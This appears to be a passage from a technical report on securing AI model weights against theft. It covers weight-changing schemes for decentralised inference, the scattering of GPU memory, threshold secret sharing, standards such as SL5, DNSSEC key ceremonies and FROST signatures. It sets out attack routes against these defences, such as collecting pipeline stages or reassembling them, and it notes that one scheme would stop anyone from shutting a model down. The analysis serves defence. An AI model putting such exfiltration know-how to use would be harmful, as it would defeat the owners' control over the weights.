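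The participants form a pipeline of S stages, each made up of consecutive layers, and the system keeps R copies of every stage. If an attacker controls a fraction p of the computers and the system assigns them at random, his chance of holding a particular stage at a given step is about pR. He can leave and rejoin under a new name to try for the stages he lacks. After T steps, his chance of having held every stage is about

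(pRT)^S,

provided that pRT is small. The fuller formula, [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S, also works for long periods. Suppose he controls one computer in 1,000 and there are 20 stages with ten copies each. After 50 steps his chance is about 8 in a billion, but after 1,000 steps it is 99.9 per cent. If the assignments change every 30 seconds, that takes little more than eight hours.

To stop this, the system keeps changing the weights without changing what the model does. Suppose one stage ends by multiplying a number by 6 and the next begins by multiplying it by 5, for a total factor of 30. The system can double the 6 and halve the 5, which gives 12 and 2.5 and leaves the total at 30. A thief who copies the first stage before the change and the second stage after it has 6 and 2.5, which give 15 instead of 30, so the model he assembles produces wrong results.

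Real stages exchange long lists of numbers, so the system uses a random invertible matrix T in place of the 2 or the 3. It multiplies the last weights of one stage by T and the first weights of the next by the inverse, T⁻¹, and both stages then discard the matrix. In Llama 3.2 1B, a model from Meta with about a billion weights, the lists have 2,048 entries. A random rotation of that size has about two million free values, far too many to guess.

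A participant does see the matrices that pass through his stage while he is there, so he can convert weights from one step to the next. Long and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker needs all S stages within three consecutive steps. They put the chance of that at some point during T steps at about

(T − 2)(3pR)^S.

In the example, this comes to 4 in 10^25 over a year of 30-second steps. The formula applies to models with skip connections, which tie the weights of each stage to the matrices on both sides of it. Without skip connections, the attacker could collect neighbouring stages in pairs at different times, and would almost certainly succeed within the year in the example.

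Long and colleagues name an honest majority as their main assumption, but their formula requires far more than half the computers to be honest. They want 3pR to stay below about 0.2, so with ten copies of each stage, the attacker must control less than one computer in 150. An attacker with one in 20 would have about a 0.8 per cent chance of getting the model in any three consecutive steps, and could expect to have it within hours. Extra copies protect the system against dropouts but increase this risk. Long and colleagues also propose obstacles that the formula doesn't count, such as leaving computers in the same stage and making newcomers wait for two steps.

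The scheme adds little overhead. With a change every 30 seconds, Long and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.2 1B answers 3 per cent more slowly, sends 0.1 per cent more data and needs 10 per cent more GPU memory. Its predictions were practically the same after 10,000 changes, or about three and a half days at that rate. They estimate that the error stays small for far longer if the system keeps a high-precision copy of the weights. In training, the changes added 1.6 per cent to the time and less than 1 per cent to the memory, and small models of the GPT-2 type learned as well with the changes as without them. This worked with Muon, an optimiser (the rule that adjusts weights during training). It would not work with the widely used Adam optimiser, which stores squared values that the system can't convert when it changes the weights.

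All of these results come from simulations on single machines. Real networks add delays, and the research did not cover attacks that exploit timing or other side channels.

### Putting mismatched stages back together

An attacker with stages from different times needs the matrix that connects them. He could calculate it by comparing the numbers where the stages meet, if the same data passed through the pipeline both times. Long and colleagues did not test this, but they consider it impractical because the data vary and the system could catch a participant who sends false numbers by comparing his output with that of other copies of his stage.

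The weights themselves seem to offer an easier way. In the example with single numbers, an attacker who has seen the first stage at both moments has a 12 and a 36. He can divide 36 by 12 to find that the system tripled the weights in between. The same division works for matrices if the model is finished and only answering questions, because its underlying weights no longer change. An attacker who has held the same stage twice can therefore use it to connect the neighbour he held alongside it the first time with the neighbour he held the second time.

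He would then need each neighbouring pair of stages only at some point, rather than all 20 stages within three steps. Under Long and colleagues' assumptions about random assignment, a given pair comes up about once in 1,100 steps, or roughly every nine hours, so he could have all 19 pairs within days. Keeping each computer in the same stage would slow him down. Long and colleagues did not consider this attack, and their figure of 4 in 10^25 doesn't allow for it. During training, the division would give only an approximate answer, because the weights change between the two moments.

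They did test retraining. They took Llama 3.2 1B, treated each layer as a stage and combined layers from different times. The result predicted text no better than a model with random weights, and its perplexity was above 60,000. They then trained it on web text until its perplexity reached 20, close to that of Meta's original. This took at least 60 per cent of the computation needed to reach the same level from scratch. Reaching 17 took about 80 per cent.

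A thief who collected every weight in the model would save less than half the cost of training it. If the same held for GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, he would still have to spend about $47 million. According to the paper, even a tenth of the original cost is beyond the reach of most attackers.

But the 60 per cent figure is for one method on one small model. The experiment broke the model at every layer boundary, while real stages usually contain several layers and leave fewer joints to repair. The paper gives no figure for that case, or for an attacker who freezes the stolen weights and trains only the connecting matrices. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and so 15 joints, those matrices have about 31 million free values in total, compared with more than a billion weights in the model. The paper also doesn't report how much training an attacker would need if he had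 most stages in matching form and trained only the missing ones. The experiments on removing layers suggest that this could take far less training.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that if the scheme works, nobody could inspect the weights for safety or shut the model down, and that this could help people who want to run a harmful service.

### CloakLM

Whenever an ordinary commercial model is running, GPU memory holds a complete copy of it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) scatters that copy within the memory to make it harder to steal. The design is meant for a company that rents GPUs in someone else's data centre and trusts its own software but not the hardware around it. An attacker with a device on the connection between processor and GPU, or with access through a neighbouring machine, could read the raw memory without touching that software.

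An attacker who can read GPU memory can normally recover a model easily, because the software loads it in order and places it in long unbroken stretches. GPU memory is divided into pages, here 2 megabytes each, and a table records what each page holds. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their pages, and it can scatter them again while the model runs. The model's own software uses the table to find the pages, and the defense assumes that the attacker does not have this table. CloakLM also fills the connection with dummy traffic to slow down copying.

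CloakLM's stated aim is "cost imposition, not secrecy". To measure how much work it adds for an attacker, the researchers copied the GPU memory with a published attack called TunnelS, then tried different arrangements of the unbroken stretches until the model gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes, or 16 layers of a Llama model, in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. CloakLM had reduced the share of the Llama model in unbroken stretches from 91 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

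Sixty-four megabytes fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 orders. As with any shuffled file, this gives little protection if the thief can tell whether two pages belong together. At two bytes per weight, each page still contains up to a million weights in their original order. If the model has a public ancestor, he could match each page to the part of the ancestor it resembles, much as the attacks on partly shielded models do with columns.

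Jain and colleagues tested only attacks that predate CloakLM and rely on the regular layout it removes. One of these, Hermes, reads the traffic between processor and GPU, and they emulated it in software because they lacked the hardware. Shuffling the layers cut the stolen model's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is chance for this small image classifier with two possible answers. They accept that determined attackers may find ways around the defence, but their own standard is that rebuilding the model should cost more than training an equivalent one. The failure of one method within eight hours is far from showing that.

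CloakLM adds little enough overhead that this may not matter to an owner who would otherwise have no protection. Scattering the pages takes 1.5 to 3 seconds and does not measurably slow answers if repeated at most once in about 1,000 steps. The dummy traffic adds about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. It slows copying 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, which would still be quick for a thief. None of this helps against someone who takes over the company's own machine, because the page table is there.

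The costs in these experiments were measured for particular attacks, and a better attack can lower them. For ArrowCloak, a better attack appeared after about a year and took only seconds to run. A thief with two shares of a model under a 3-of-5 threshold would have to pay the full cost of training the model himself, and no future method of analysing those two shares could reduce that cost.

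## Storing model weights under a threshold

To get perfect secrecy for the weights, the owner of a one-terabyte model can split the whole file with Shamir's scheme, which takes five terabytes under a 3-of-5 threshold. Two other designs use less storage because they encrypt the file and apply Shamir's scheme only to the key. In one, the custodians also divide the encrypted file among themselves, which takes 1.67 terabytes in total. In the other, the encrypted file stays in one piece, and the owner can copy it anywhere. Neither of these two designs gives the weights perfect secrecy.

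### Sharing the weights directly

The dealer shares each byte of the file separately, which takes a trillion polynomials and two terabytes of random data. To recover the model, three custodians send their shares, three terabytes in total, to one machine, which takes 40 minutes over a ten-gigabit line.

Storage is affordable for a single finished model. Five terabytes would fit on one ordinary hard drive, and the model may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Generating the random numbers and transferring the data are more inconvenient, especially if the owner wants to store many versions.

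Perfect secrecy also requires the rest of the system to be as strong. Krawczyk (1993) pointed out in *Secret Sharing Made Short* that most implementations of perfect secret sharing are only computationally secure, because the dealer encrypts the shares for delivery or makes them with a pseudorandom generator. An eavesdropper who records three encrypted shares on their way to the custodians can read the model if anyone ever breaks that encryption. To rule this out, the dealer would have to deliver the shares by hand on drives.

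### Krawczyk's scheme

Krawczyk accepted computational secrecy and used it to save space. For the one-terabyte model, the dealer does the following:

1. Draw a random 32-byte key and encrypt the file with it.
2. Disperse the encrypted file into five pieces of 333 gigabytes, any three of which restore it.
3. Divide the key with Shamir's scheme under a 3-of-5 threshold.
4. Give each custodian one piece of the encrypted file and one share of the key, sending the key share over a private channel.

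The dealer then erases the key and the original file. To recover the model, three custodians combine their pieces into the encrypted file and their shares into the key, and decrypt. The pieces take up 1.67 terabytes in total and the key shares 160 bytes. The pieces can't be smaller, because any three of them must together hold as much data as the file. The dealer needs 96 random bytes, where direct sharing needs two terabytes. Krawczyk's example was a confidential database on five servers, where his method adds 66 per cent to the storage and direct sharing adds 400 per cent.

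The saving depends on the secret being much longer than the encryption key. *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (2025) uses the example of a 512-symbol secret, a 128-symbol key and a 2-of-3 threshold. Direct sharing gives each custodian 512 symbols, and Krawczyk's method gives each one 384. For a 32-byte signing key under a 3-of-5 threshold, the method would increase each custodian's share from 32 bytes to 43.

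Secrecy is perfect for the key shares and computational for the weights. Krawczyk proved that exploiting two custodians' stolen pieces is at least as hard as breaking the cipher. Suppose an attacker had a program that could determine, from two custodians' pieces, which of two models the dealer had stored. Given an encrypted copy of one of the two models, he could disperse it himself and use two random numbers as the key shares. The program would work just as well on these pieces, because any two shares of a 3-of-5 threshold are random numbers unrelated to the key. Its output would therefore reveal which model was in the encrypted copy, which a sound cipher prevents.

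As long as the cipher is secure, the scheme also compares well with the ramp scheme, which needs 2.5 terabytes for the same five custodians and leaks some information to a thief with two pieces. Krawczyk objected that designers of ramp schemes can measure how much information leaks, but not what it means or how hard it is to extract.

The basic version relies on the custodians to return the pieces they received. With many ciphers, a custodian who alters his piece changes the recovered weights without triggering an error. Krawczyk proposes that the dealer sign the pieces, or use a technique called distributed fingerprints that needs less computation, so that whoever recovers the model can discard altered pieces. With five custodians, two can alter their pieces and the remaining three are still enough to recover the model.

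### Sharing only the key

The secrecy proof would still hold if the thief had the whole encrypted file along with his two key shares. Secrecy therefore doesn't require dispersing the file, so the owner can encrypt the model, divide the key among the custodians and put the encrypted file on ordinary storage. Shamir had this kind of use in mind in 1979. Encrypting the key would leave the owner with another key to protect, which a threshold scheme avoids.

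Custodians no longer need data centres, since a 32-byte key share fits on a smart card or a sheet of paper. But if the encrypted file is stored at only one site, a single fire can destroy it. To survive the loss of any two sites, the owner of a one-terabyte file needs three full copies, which take up three terabytes. Krawczyk's scheme needs 1.67 terabytes for the same protection.

The more important difference appears if the key leaks, for example from a machine that encrypted or decrypted the model. Anyone with a copy of the encrypted file can then read all of it, even if they made the copy years earlier. Re-encrypting the model with a new key doesn't help, because the old key still opens the old copy. Under Krawczyk's scheme, someone with the leaked key must also collect three pieces of the encrypted file.

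A thief with the key and only two pieces may still recover two thirds of the weights. Kapusta and Memmi (2022) note in *PE-AONT* that modern implementations use systematic codes, which leave large stretches of the encrypted file intact in some of the pieces. The thief can decrypt those stretches with the key. In *Circular All-Or-Nothing*, Kapusta, Memmi and Rambaud (2019) had credited Krawczyk's scheme with protecting data against a thief who has the key but too few pieces, though not against an attacker who can choose the data to be encrypted. At most, the scheme prevents a thief with the key from recovering the complete file.

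Rabin's original dispersal, which mixes the data, is not much better against a thief who has the key. Suppose the file is again 42, 10, 5 and the arithmetic is modulo 97. The cipher uses the key, 60, to generate the masks 30, 71 and 8, so the encrypted file is 72, 81, 13. Site 1 receives the sum of these numbers, 69. A thief with the key can generate the masks too and subtract their sum, 12, from 69. This gives him 57, the same piece that site 1 would have held if nobody had encrypted the file. As in plain dispersal, two pieces then give him two equations for every three numbers.

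A thief who breaks the cipher and works out the key for himself ends up in the same position.

| Design | Storage | What two custodians' pieces reveal | What they reveal if the key leaks or the cipher fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sharing | 5 TB | Nothing | Nothing, since there is no key |
| Krawczyk's scheme | 1.67 TB | Nothing that anyone can feasibly compute | Up to two thirds of the weights |
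| Sharing only the key | 1 TB per copy | Nothing that anyone can feasibly compute | All the weights, if the thief has copied the encrypted file |

The last column matters more the longer a model stays useful. A cipher that fails in 30 years would expose a state archive that is still sensitive, but by then probably nobody would want to steal the model. A leaked key is the more pressing risk for weights, because a key can leak on any day that somebody uses it.

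### All-or-nothing transforms

An owner who worries about a leaked key can encode the file so that no part of it is readable without the whole. Rivest (1997) invented this kind of encoding, in *All-or-Nothing Encryption and the Package Transform*, to slow brute-force searches for short keys. US export rules at the time restricted some users to 40-bit keys, and an attacker could test each key by decrypting a single block of the message. The encoding forces the attacker to decrypt the entire message for every guess. For an eight-megabyte message, that multiplies the work by about a million, so a 40-bit key becomes as hard to find as a 60-bit one.

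His method, the *package transform*, starts with a random key that masks each block of the file. With the key 60 and the masks above, the blocks 42, 10, 5 become 72, 81, 13. A public function then scrambles each masked block together with its position. Suppose the scrambled values add up to 25. The transform adds this to the key and appends the result, 85, as an extra block. (Rivest's version uses XOR instead of addition.)

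Anyone with all four blocks can recompute the 25, subtract it from 85 to get the key, and remove the masks. Someone who lacks the 81 can't compute the 25, and so can't get the key from the 85. Because anyone with the whole package can undo the transform, the owner then encrypts the package with an ordinary secret key. If that outer key leaks, a thief with only part of the file can remove the outer encryption but still can't recover the inner key.

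Rivest estimated that the whole process takes about three times as much computation as ordinary encryption. That was a serious burden in 1997, but three passes over a terabyte take about 15 minutes at the 3,380 megabytes a second that Shor and colleagues measured in 2018.

Rivest defined an all-or-nothing transform as one for which it is infeasible to compute anything about any message block if even one output block is missing. He omitted the formal proof for the package transform. Desai (2000), in *The Security of All-or-Nothing Encryption*, later gave a formal definition that captures resistance to key search, the property Rivest originally wanted.

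The random key is essential. Some later transforms mix the blocks by a fixed public rule, without randomness. *On Security Properties of All-or-nothing Transforms* (2021) proves that these give perfect secrecy only if every possible input is equally likely. Model weights are far from uniformly distributed, so a thief can test guesses against the blocks he holds, as with plain dispersal. Adding randomness to the input restores perfect secrecy whatever the data's distribution.

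An all-or-nothing transform requires every block for recovery, so it can't substitute for a 3-of-5 threshold. Rivest described it as a computational secret sharing scheme in which all the shares are necessary. If one block is damaged, the whole message is probably lost.

*AONT-RS* (Resch and Plank, 2011) adds tolerance for lost pieces by combining a variant of the package transform with Reed-Solomon coding. Resch worked for Cleversafe, the company that sold the storage system. For a 3-of-5 threshold, the system appends a known value to the file, encrypts both with a random key, and computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the encrypted data. It combines the hash with the key by XOR and appends the result to the encrypted data. It then cuts this package into three pieces and calculates two more, so that any three restore it. The known value serves as a check. If a piece has changed, the hash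 differs, the computed key is wrong, and the known value decrypts to noise.

The pieces take up about 1.67 terabytes, as in Krawczyk's scheme, and the owner has no key to store or share. Resch and Plank argue that fewer than three pieces contain too little information to rebuild the package. A threshold scheme must also guarantee that a thief with fewer than three pieces learns nothing about any part of the file, and here that guarantee depends on the cipher and the hash.

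AONT-RS also lacks the protection against a leaked key that Rivest's two layers provide. According to Kapusta and Memmi, its designers did not intend the transformed data to be encrypted a second time. The random key exists only while a machine is writing or reading the file, but a thief who copies it then can decrypt any intact piece of the file he holds. Kapusta and colleagues make this criticism of IBM's cloud storage, which uses AONT-RS. An owner can restore the protection by encrypting the package with an outer key before the coding step and dividing that key among the custodians. A thief with two pieces then needs both keys, although both layers fail if the cipher is broken.

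Newer designs encrypt only once. *Bastion* encrypts the file, XORs all the encrypted blocks together, and then XORs the result into each block. Kapusta and colleagues' circular design XORs each block with the one before it and hides the starting value of the encryption behind blocks from every other fragment. A thief who knows the key still needs this starting value, which nobody stores in one place. Bastion withstands a thief who has the key and all but two blocks, while the circular design aims to withstand one who has the key and all but one fragment.

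Both designs assume that the cipher's output looks random to someone who knows the key but not the starting value, whereas the usual assumption about ciphers is that the key is secret. Both designs also need every fragment for recovery. The owner could add error correction to get a 3-of-5 threshold, but this version would need its own proof, because in Kapusta and colleagues' security model the thief gets whole fragments, not the mixtures of fragments that error correction produces.

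*PE-AONT* saves more time by leaving some fragments unencrypted and mixing them with the encrypted ones to hide them. With three of four fragments encrypted, Kapusta and Memmi consider the data safe from a thief who has the key but not all the fragments. If a smaller proportion is encrypted, a thief who steals fragments from two sites can cancel masks against each other. At the speed above, encrypting only three quarters of a one-terabyte file saves little more than a minute, which hardly justifies relying on a less familiar design.

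### Copies outside the threshold

These methods protect only the copies that the owner puts through them. Memmi and colleagues conclude that the owner has to trust every machine used to create, divide, reassemble or view the data, because she can't make data readable for an authorised user and also keep it from an intruder on the same machine.

An AI company has many such machines. If each running copy of a one-terabyte model occupies 16 accelerators, a fleet of 16,000 accelerators holds 1,000 complete copies in memory. There may be more copies on the disks that the machines load them from.

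Training also leaves copies of the weights. If a 90-day run saves them every six hours, it produces 360 checkpoints, and the last few dozen may be nearly as good as the finished model. Storing all the checkpoints takes 360 terabytes unprotected, 600 under Krawczyk's scheme and 1,800 with direct sharing. Encrypting each checkpoint with its own key and secret-sharing only the keys adds less than 60 kilobytes to the unprotected total.

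Reloading checkpoints quickly is harder than storing them securely. When a training run crashes at night, the cluster has to reload its latest checkpoint without waiting for three custodians. The company will therefore be tempted to keep the key where the cluster can use it, but an intruder on the cluster can then use it too. As a compromise, the cluster could leave only the newest checkpoints readable and encrypt older ones with a public key whose private key is shared among the custodians. The cluster could encrypt checkpoints without help, but decrypting them would require three custodians.

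An owner who puts an existing model under a threshold also has to find and erase every earlier copy, including those in routine backups. This is much easier if all copies were encrypted from the start, because destroying the key makes them unreadable. RAND's 2024 report on weight theft recommends keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Those measures help protect the working copies, which a threshold cannot cover.

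### Two approvals in software

A company can also require two people to approve each use of the weights without splitting the weights or their key. Usually, an employee files a request, a colleague approves it, and an access-control program releases the file or its key. The key stays whole in a key management system, and only the program enforces the two-person rule.

An administrator of that system may be able to get round the rule by approving his own request from a second account, changing the list of approvers, altering the program or restoring the key from a backup. An intruder who takes over the administrator's account can do the same. None of this works against a key under a 3-of-5 threshold if the custodians keep their shares on separate devices, because the system doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the key. Both arrangements fail if an intruder controls the devices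 of enough approvers or custodians, or deceives enough of them.

Software has practical advantages over a mathematical threshold. It can record who asked for access and why, limit access to an hour, and handle hundreds of requests a day. It can also remove an approver immediately, whereas a custodian who leaves the company keeps a working share until the owner refreshes the shares. A mathematical threshold enforces nothing once the key is recovered. From then on, only software prevents the machine from keeping a copy of the key, which could be used next time without the custodians.

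A hardware security module is an intermediate option that keeps the key whole but checks approvals internally, so the administrator of the surrounding computer can't simply change the approval rule. The module's software still enforces that rule, and a flaw in the software could release the key without any approvals.

### Current standards and laboratory practice

The most detailed public requirements for protecting weights are in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft (version 0.1) that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published in March 2026 for a non-profit task force with members from AI laboratories. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of RAND's five levels and is intended to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft supplements SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach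 SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Its control AC-3(2) requires *dual authorisation*, meaning approval by two people, for privileged operations that each organisation defines, with emphasis on those involving the protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must have the highest of five staff clearance levels. The organisation can enforce the rule with "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows", so approval software alone is enough to comply. NIST's accompanying text advises organisations to consider rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, and to weigh the risk of waiting for two approvals in an emergency.

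Other controls concern keys and running copies:

| Control | Requirement |
|---|---|
| SC-28(3) | AI accelerators keep their keys in a dedicated secure element that the host computer can't read |
| SC-49 | Hardware, not the host's software, separates the accelerator's protected memory from the host |
| SR-9 | Accelerators resist tampering wherever sensitive data are unencrypted, including during computation |
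| SC-7(10) | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the isolated network that holds the weights |
| PE-2(3) | Two authorised people are present at all times in the secure area |

The keys in SC-28(3) encrypt data entering and leaving the chip and prove the chip's identity. The control doesn't specify who must hold the key to a stored model. In SC-49, NIST describes hardware-enforced separation as stronger than software-enforced separation. That passage is about separating two parts of a system, but the reasoning also applies to approval rules, since an administrator can change a program more easily than a chip.

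The limit on outgoing data protects the complete copies of the weights that secret sharing leaves exposed. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a rate, but at about 250 kilobits a second, sending out a terabyte would take a year. Larger transfers have to go out on encrypted physical media, so a company sending pieces of a model to custodians at other sites would probably have to ship them on encrypted drives.

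None of the draft's controls requires secret sharing of the weights. This may be partly because version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, while splitting a key among five people takes an afternoon. The draft leaves many other measures to later versions.

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* gives more general advice on stored keys. It recommends secure enclaves for data during processing, and encryption and key management software for API keys, the credentials that programs use to call a service. None of these measures divides a key among several people.

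No leading AI laboratory has publicly disclosed that it uses secret sharing to store its weights, but some have described requiring approval from more than one person. OpenAI said in June 2024 that granting access to the storage holding its research models' weights required multi-party approval. Anthropic said in May 2025, when it tightened its security for Claude Opus 4, that it had introduced two-party authorisation for access to weights, along with early limits on outgoing bandwidth. Neither company said in these statements that its approval rule was cryptographic. Laboratories keep most of their security arrangements confidential, so one could be dividing its keys without having announced it. The Institute for Security and Technology judges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier AI organisations falls short of Level 5, and that they will probably automate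 AI research before they reach it.

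## Signing without assembling the key

Approval software leaves a key whole all the time, while secret sharing keeps it divided until someone needs a signature. Three custodians then send their shares to one machine, which rebuilds the key, signs with it, and is supposed to erase it afterward. An intruder who copies the key from that machine can sign anything from then on. A company that signs one software release a month exposes its key twelve times a year, and one that signs login tokens all day has to keep the key assembled the whole time.

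The owner can reduce this risk by letting the key exist only inside a device designed to keep it from leaving. She can also have the custodians compute the signature from their shares, so the whole key doesn't exist anywhere.

### The root key ceremony

The best-documented guarded key is the root key signing key of the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns internet names into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to the directory's entries so that computers can detect forged ones. These signatures form chains that all start from the root key, so anyone who copied it could forge the first link of every chain. The root key signs only the short list of keys for the top level of the directory. Verisign uses the working key on that list for everyday signing.

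IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the rules for the root key. IANA is part of ICANN, which coordinates internet names. The 2,048-bit RSA key stays in hardware security modules at two sites in the United States. Three of seven *crypto officers* must be present to activate a module, and enough of them must stay while it is active. The officers come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or Verisign.

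According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, each officer keeps the key to a safe deposit box at the site, and the activating smart card stays in the box. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy publishes, so the PIN provides no protection. The protection comes from the guarded rooms, the safes and the number of people watching.

The three cards only switch the device on, and the signing key is whole inside it. Secret sharing protects the backups. The module exports encrypted copies of the signing key, which stay in sealed bags in the safes at the two sites. Seven other people hold shares of the key that decrypts these copies, and any five shares are enough to reconstruct it. They keep their shares on smart cards in their own custody, ideally in a bank. Five of them couldn't sign anything without an encrypted copy from one of the safes. Recovery is still possible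 if two of them lose their cards, and IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* says that planning for a new division starts once more than one share is lost.

Activation has a lower threshold because it is routine and shouldn't fail when someone can't attend. Recovery has a higher one because it should almost never happen and nobody monitors the shareholders from day to day.

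A signing ceremony usually takes three to four hours. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, last revised in 2018, lists at least 13 people required to attend, including an outside auditor and two people who open the safes. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) publishes the video, annotated script and logs of the ceremony held in Culpeper, Virginia, on 12 November 2026, which produced the signatures for the first quarter of 2027. It includes four signing logs timed within 15 minutes of one another. One is for moving the current change of keys to its next phase, one is for extending the present phase, and two are for backing out of the change. With all four prepared, the operator can presumably postpone or reverse the change without calling the officers back.

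That change, or *rollover*, shows how long it takes to replace a key that millions of machines trust. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the dates:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| IANA generates the new key, KSK-2024 | 26 April 2024 |
| IANA publishes it in the root zone | 11 January 2025 |
| The new key takes over signing from KSK-2017 | 11 October 2026 |
| Planned revocation of KSK-2017 | 11 January 2027 |
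| Planned removal of KSK-2017 | 22 March 2027 |

In July 2026 ICANN said that more than 95 per cent of reporting resolvers (the servers that look up names for users) had adopted the new key. On 15 October it announced that the switch had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS.

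KSK-2017 no longer signs, but resolvers will trust it until ICANN revokes it, so for now a thief could use either key. Guarding a key in hardware also ties its owner to a type of device. ICANN needed a new key because it was switching to new hardware security modules, and it abandoned KSK-2023, an earlier replacement it had already generated.

A ceremony works for a key that signs a few times a year, but a login service has to leave its module switched on. An intruder who takes over the connected server can then request signatures without extracting the key. Security also depends on every module working as designed, because each one contains the complete key. An owner who doesn't want to rely on any single device has to sign with the shares without assembling the key.

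### Adding up partial signatures

Shamir's scheme recovers the secret as a weighted sum of shares. If a signature needs only a multiple of the secret, each custodian can first multiply their own share by the same factor, and the weighted sum of the results is that multiple of the secret.

In the running example, the secret key is 42 and the arithmetic is modulo 97. Custodians 1, 3 and 5 have the shares 57, 20 and 23, with the weights 14, 23 and 61. Suppose a signature requires the key times 10. The custodians compute

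10 × 14 × 57 = 26, 10 × 23 × 20 = 41 and 10 × 61 × 23 = 62 (modulo 97).

The three results add up to 129, which is 32 modulo 97. Multiplying 10 by the key, 42, also gives 32 modulo 97, although no machine ever held the key.

But these numbers aren't safe to publish. Everyone knows the 10, so anyone can divide 32 by 10 modulo 97 and get the key, 42. Anyone who sees custodian 1's 26 can also divide it by 10 × 14 and get his share, 57. So each custodian has to add a random number before publishing, as the owner of the safe code did with her mask.

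*Schnorr signatures*, named after Claus Schnorr, already have room for such a number. The signer draws a fresh nonce r, as in ECDSA, and publishes R = gʳ. A hash function turns R, the public key and the message into a number c, the challenge. The signature consists of R and

z = r + c × s,

where s is the secret key. A verifier who knows the public key Y = gˢ checks that gᶻ = R × Yᶜ. The r hides c × s, and because the equation contains only addition and multiplication by a public number, custodians can split both r and s among themselves. Ed25519, a common type of elliptic-curve signature, is a version of this method.

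### FROST

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, RFC 9591, 2024) specifies how custodians can produce such a signature in two rounds of messages. A coordinator, who needs no share, chooses which custodians take part and passes messages between them.

In the first round, each participating custodian i draws two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the coordinator the commitments Dᵢ = g^dᵢ and Eᵢ = g^eᵢ. Custodians can do this before they know what they will sign.

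In the second round, the coordinator sends every participant the message and the list of all commitments. Each of them then does the following:

1. Compute a *binding factor* ρᵢ for each participant by hashing the public key, the message, the whole list of commitments and that participant's number.
2. Multiply all the values Dᵢ × Eᵢ^ρᵢ together to get R.
3. Hash R, the public key and the message to get the challenge c.
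4. Send the coordinator the response zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + c × λᵢ × f(i), where f(i) is his share and λᵢ its weight.
5. Delete the two nonces.

The coordinator adds up the responses to get z and publishes R and z as the signature.

For the running example, suppose the hash functions produce the binding factors below and the challenge 10.

| Custodian | Nonces d and e | Binding factor ρ | d + ρe | Challenge × weight × share | Response |
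|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 3 | 4 | 17 | 26 | 43 |
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 6 | 20 | 41 | 61 |
| 5 | 11 and 7 | 2 | 25 | 62 | 87 |

The responses add up to 191, which is 94 modulo 97. As in Feldman's scheme, the example uses g = 16 and multiplies modulo 389, so the public key is 25. The masked nonces add up to 62, so R is 16⁶², or 178. A verifier computes 16⁹⁴ and 178 × 25¹⁰, gets 17 for both, and accepts the signature. The signature doesn't reveal that three people made it, or which three. Connolly and colleagues include a version whose signatures pass the ordinary Ed25519 check, so an owner can introduce FROST without changing the software that verifies her signatures.

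The second nonce prevents a forgery that worked on earlier threshold versions of Schnorr's method. Suppose each custodian had only one nonce, and custodian 1 took part in two signatures at once, with nonces 17 and 30 and challenges 4 and 6. His two responses would add up to a valid response for nonce 47 and challenge 10, a challenge he never received. A dishonest participant with many signing sessions open can choose his commitments after seeing everyone else's, and so adjust the challenges until their sum matches the challenge for a message of his own. Fabrice Benhamouda and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for a 256-bit key, a few hundred simultaneous sessions make this quick on an ordinary computer. In FROST, changing the message or anyone's commitment changes all the binding factors, and with them the honest custodians' masked nonces, so the attacker can't fix the sums in advance.

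Reusing nonces in FROST can reveal a custodian's share. If custodian 1 reused his nonces and got the same binding factor with the challenge 20, he would answer 17 + 52 = 69. Subtracting his earlier answer of 43 gives 26 again, from which his share can be calculated. Ordinary Ed25519 avoids repeated nonces by deriving them from the key and the message, but Connolly and colleagues warn that doing this when several parties sign allows complete key recovery. A dishonest participant could request a signature on the same message twice and change only his own commitment. The others would then repeat their nonces but answer a different challenge. FROST therefore derives each nonce by hashing 32 fresh random bytes together with the share, which keeps the chance of a repeat below 2^−128 for up to 2^64 signatures. A custodian who runs his signer on a virtual machine also mustn't restore a snapshot taken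 between the two rounds, since that would bring back nonces he has already used.

A custodian who sends a wrong response can spoil a signature, but the coordinator can identify him because it knows g^f(i) for every custodian and can check each response separately. The coordinator then has to start again with someone else, so under a 3-of-5 threshold two uncooperative custodians can slow signing but not stop it. The protocol assumes that fewer than three custodians are dishonest. It doesn't check whether they should sign the message, so custodians who are deceived about what they are signing will still produce a valid signature.

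### Generating the key in pieces

FROST signs without assembling the key. But if a dealer made the shares, one machine had the whole key at the start and may have kept a copy. RFC 9591 describes the dealer method in an appendix and mentions *distributed key generation* as the alternative, but doesn't specify a protocol for it.

The usual method, which goes back to Torben Pedersen in 1991, makes every custodian a dealer of his own random number. For a 3-of-5 threshold, it works like this:

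1. Each custodian draws a random polynomial of degree at most 2 and publishes Feldman commitments to its coefficients.
2. He sends every other custodian the value of his polynomial at that custodian's number, over a private channel.
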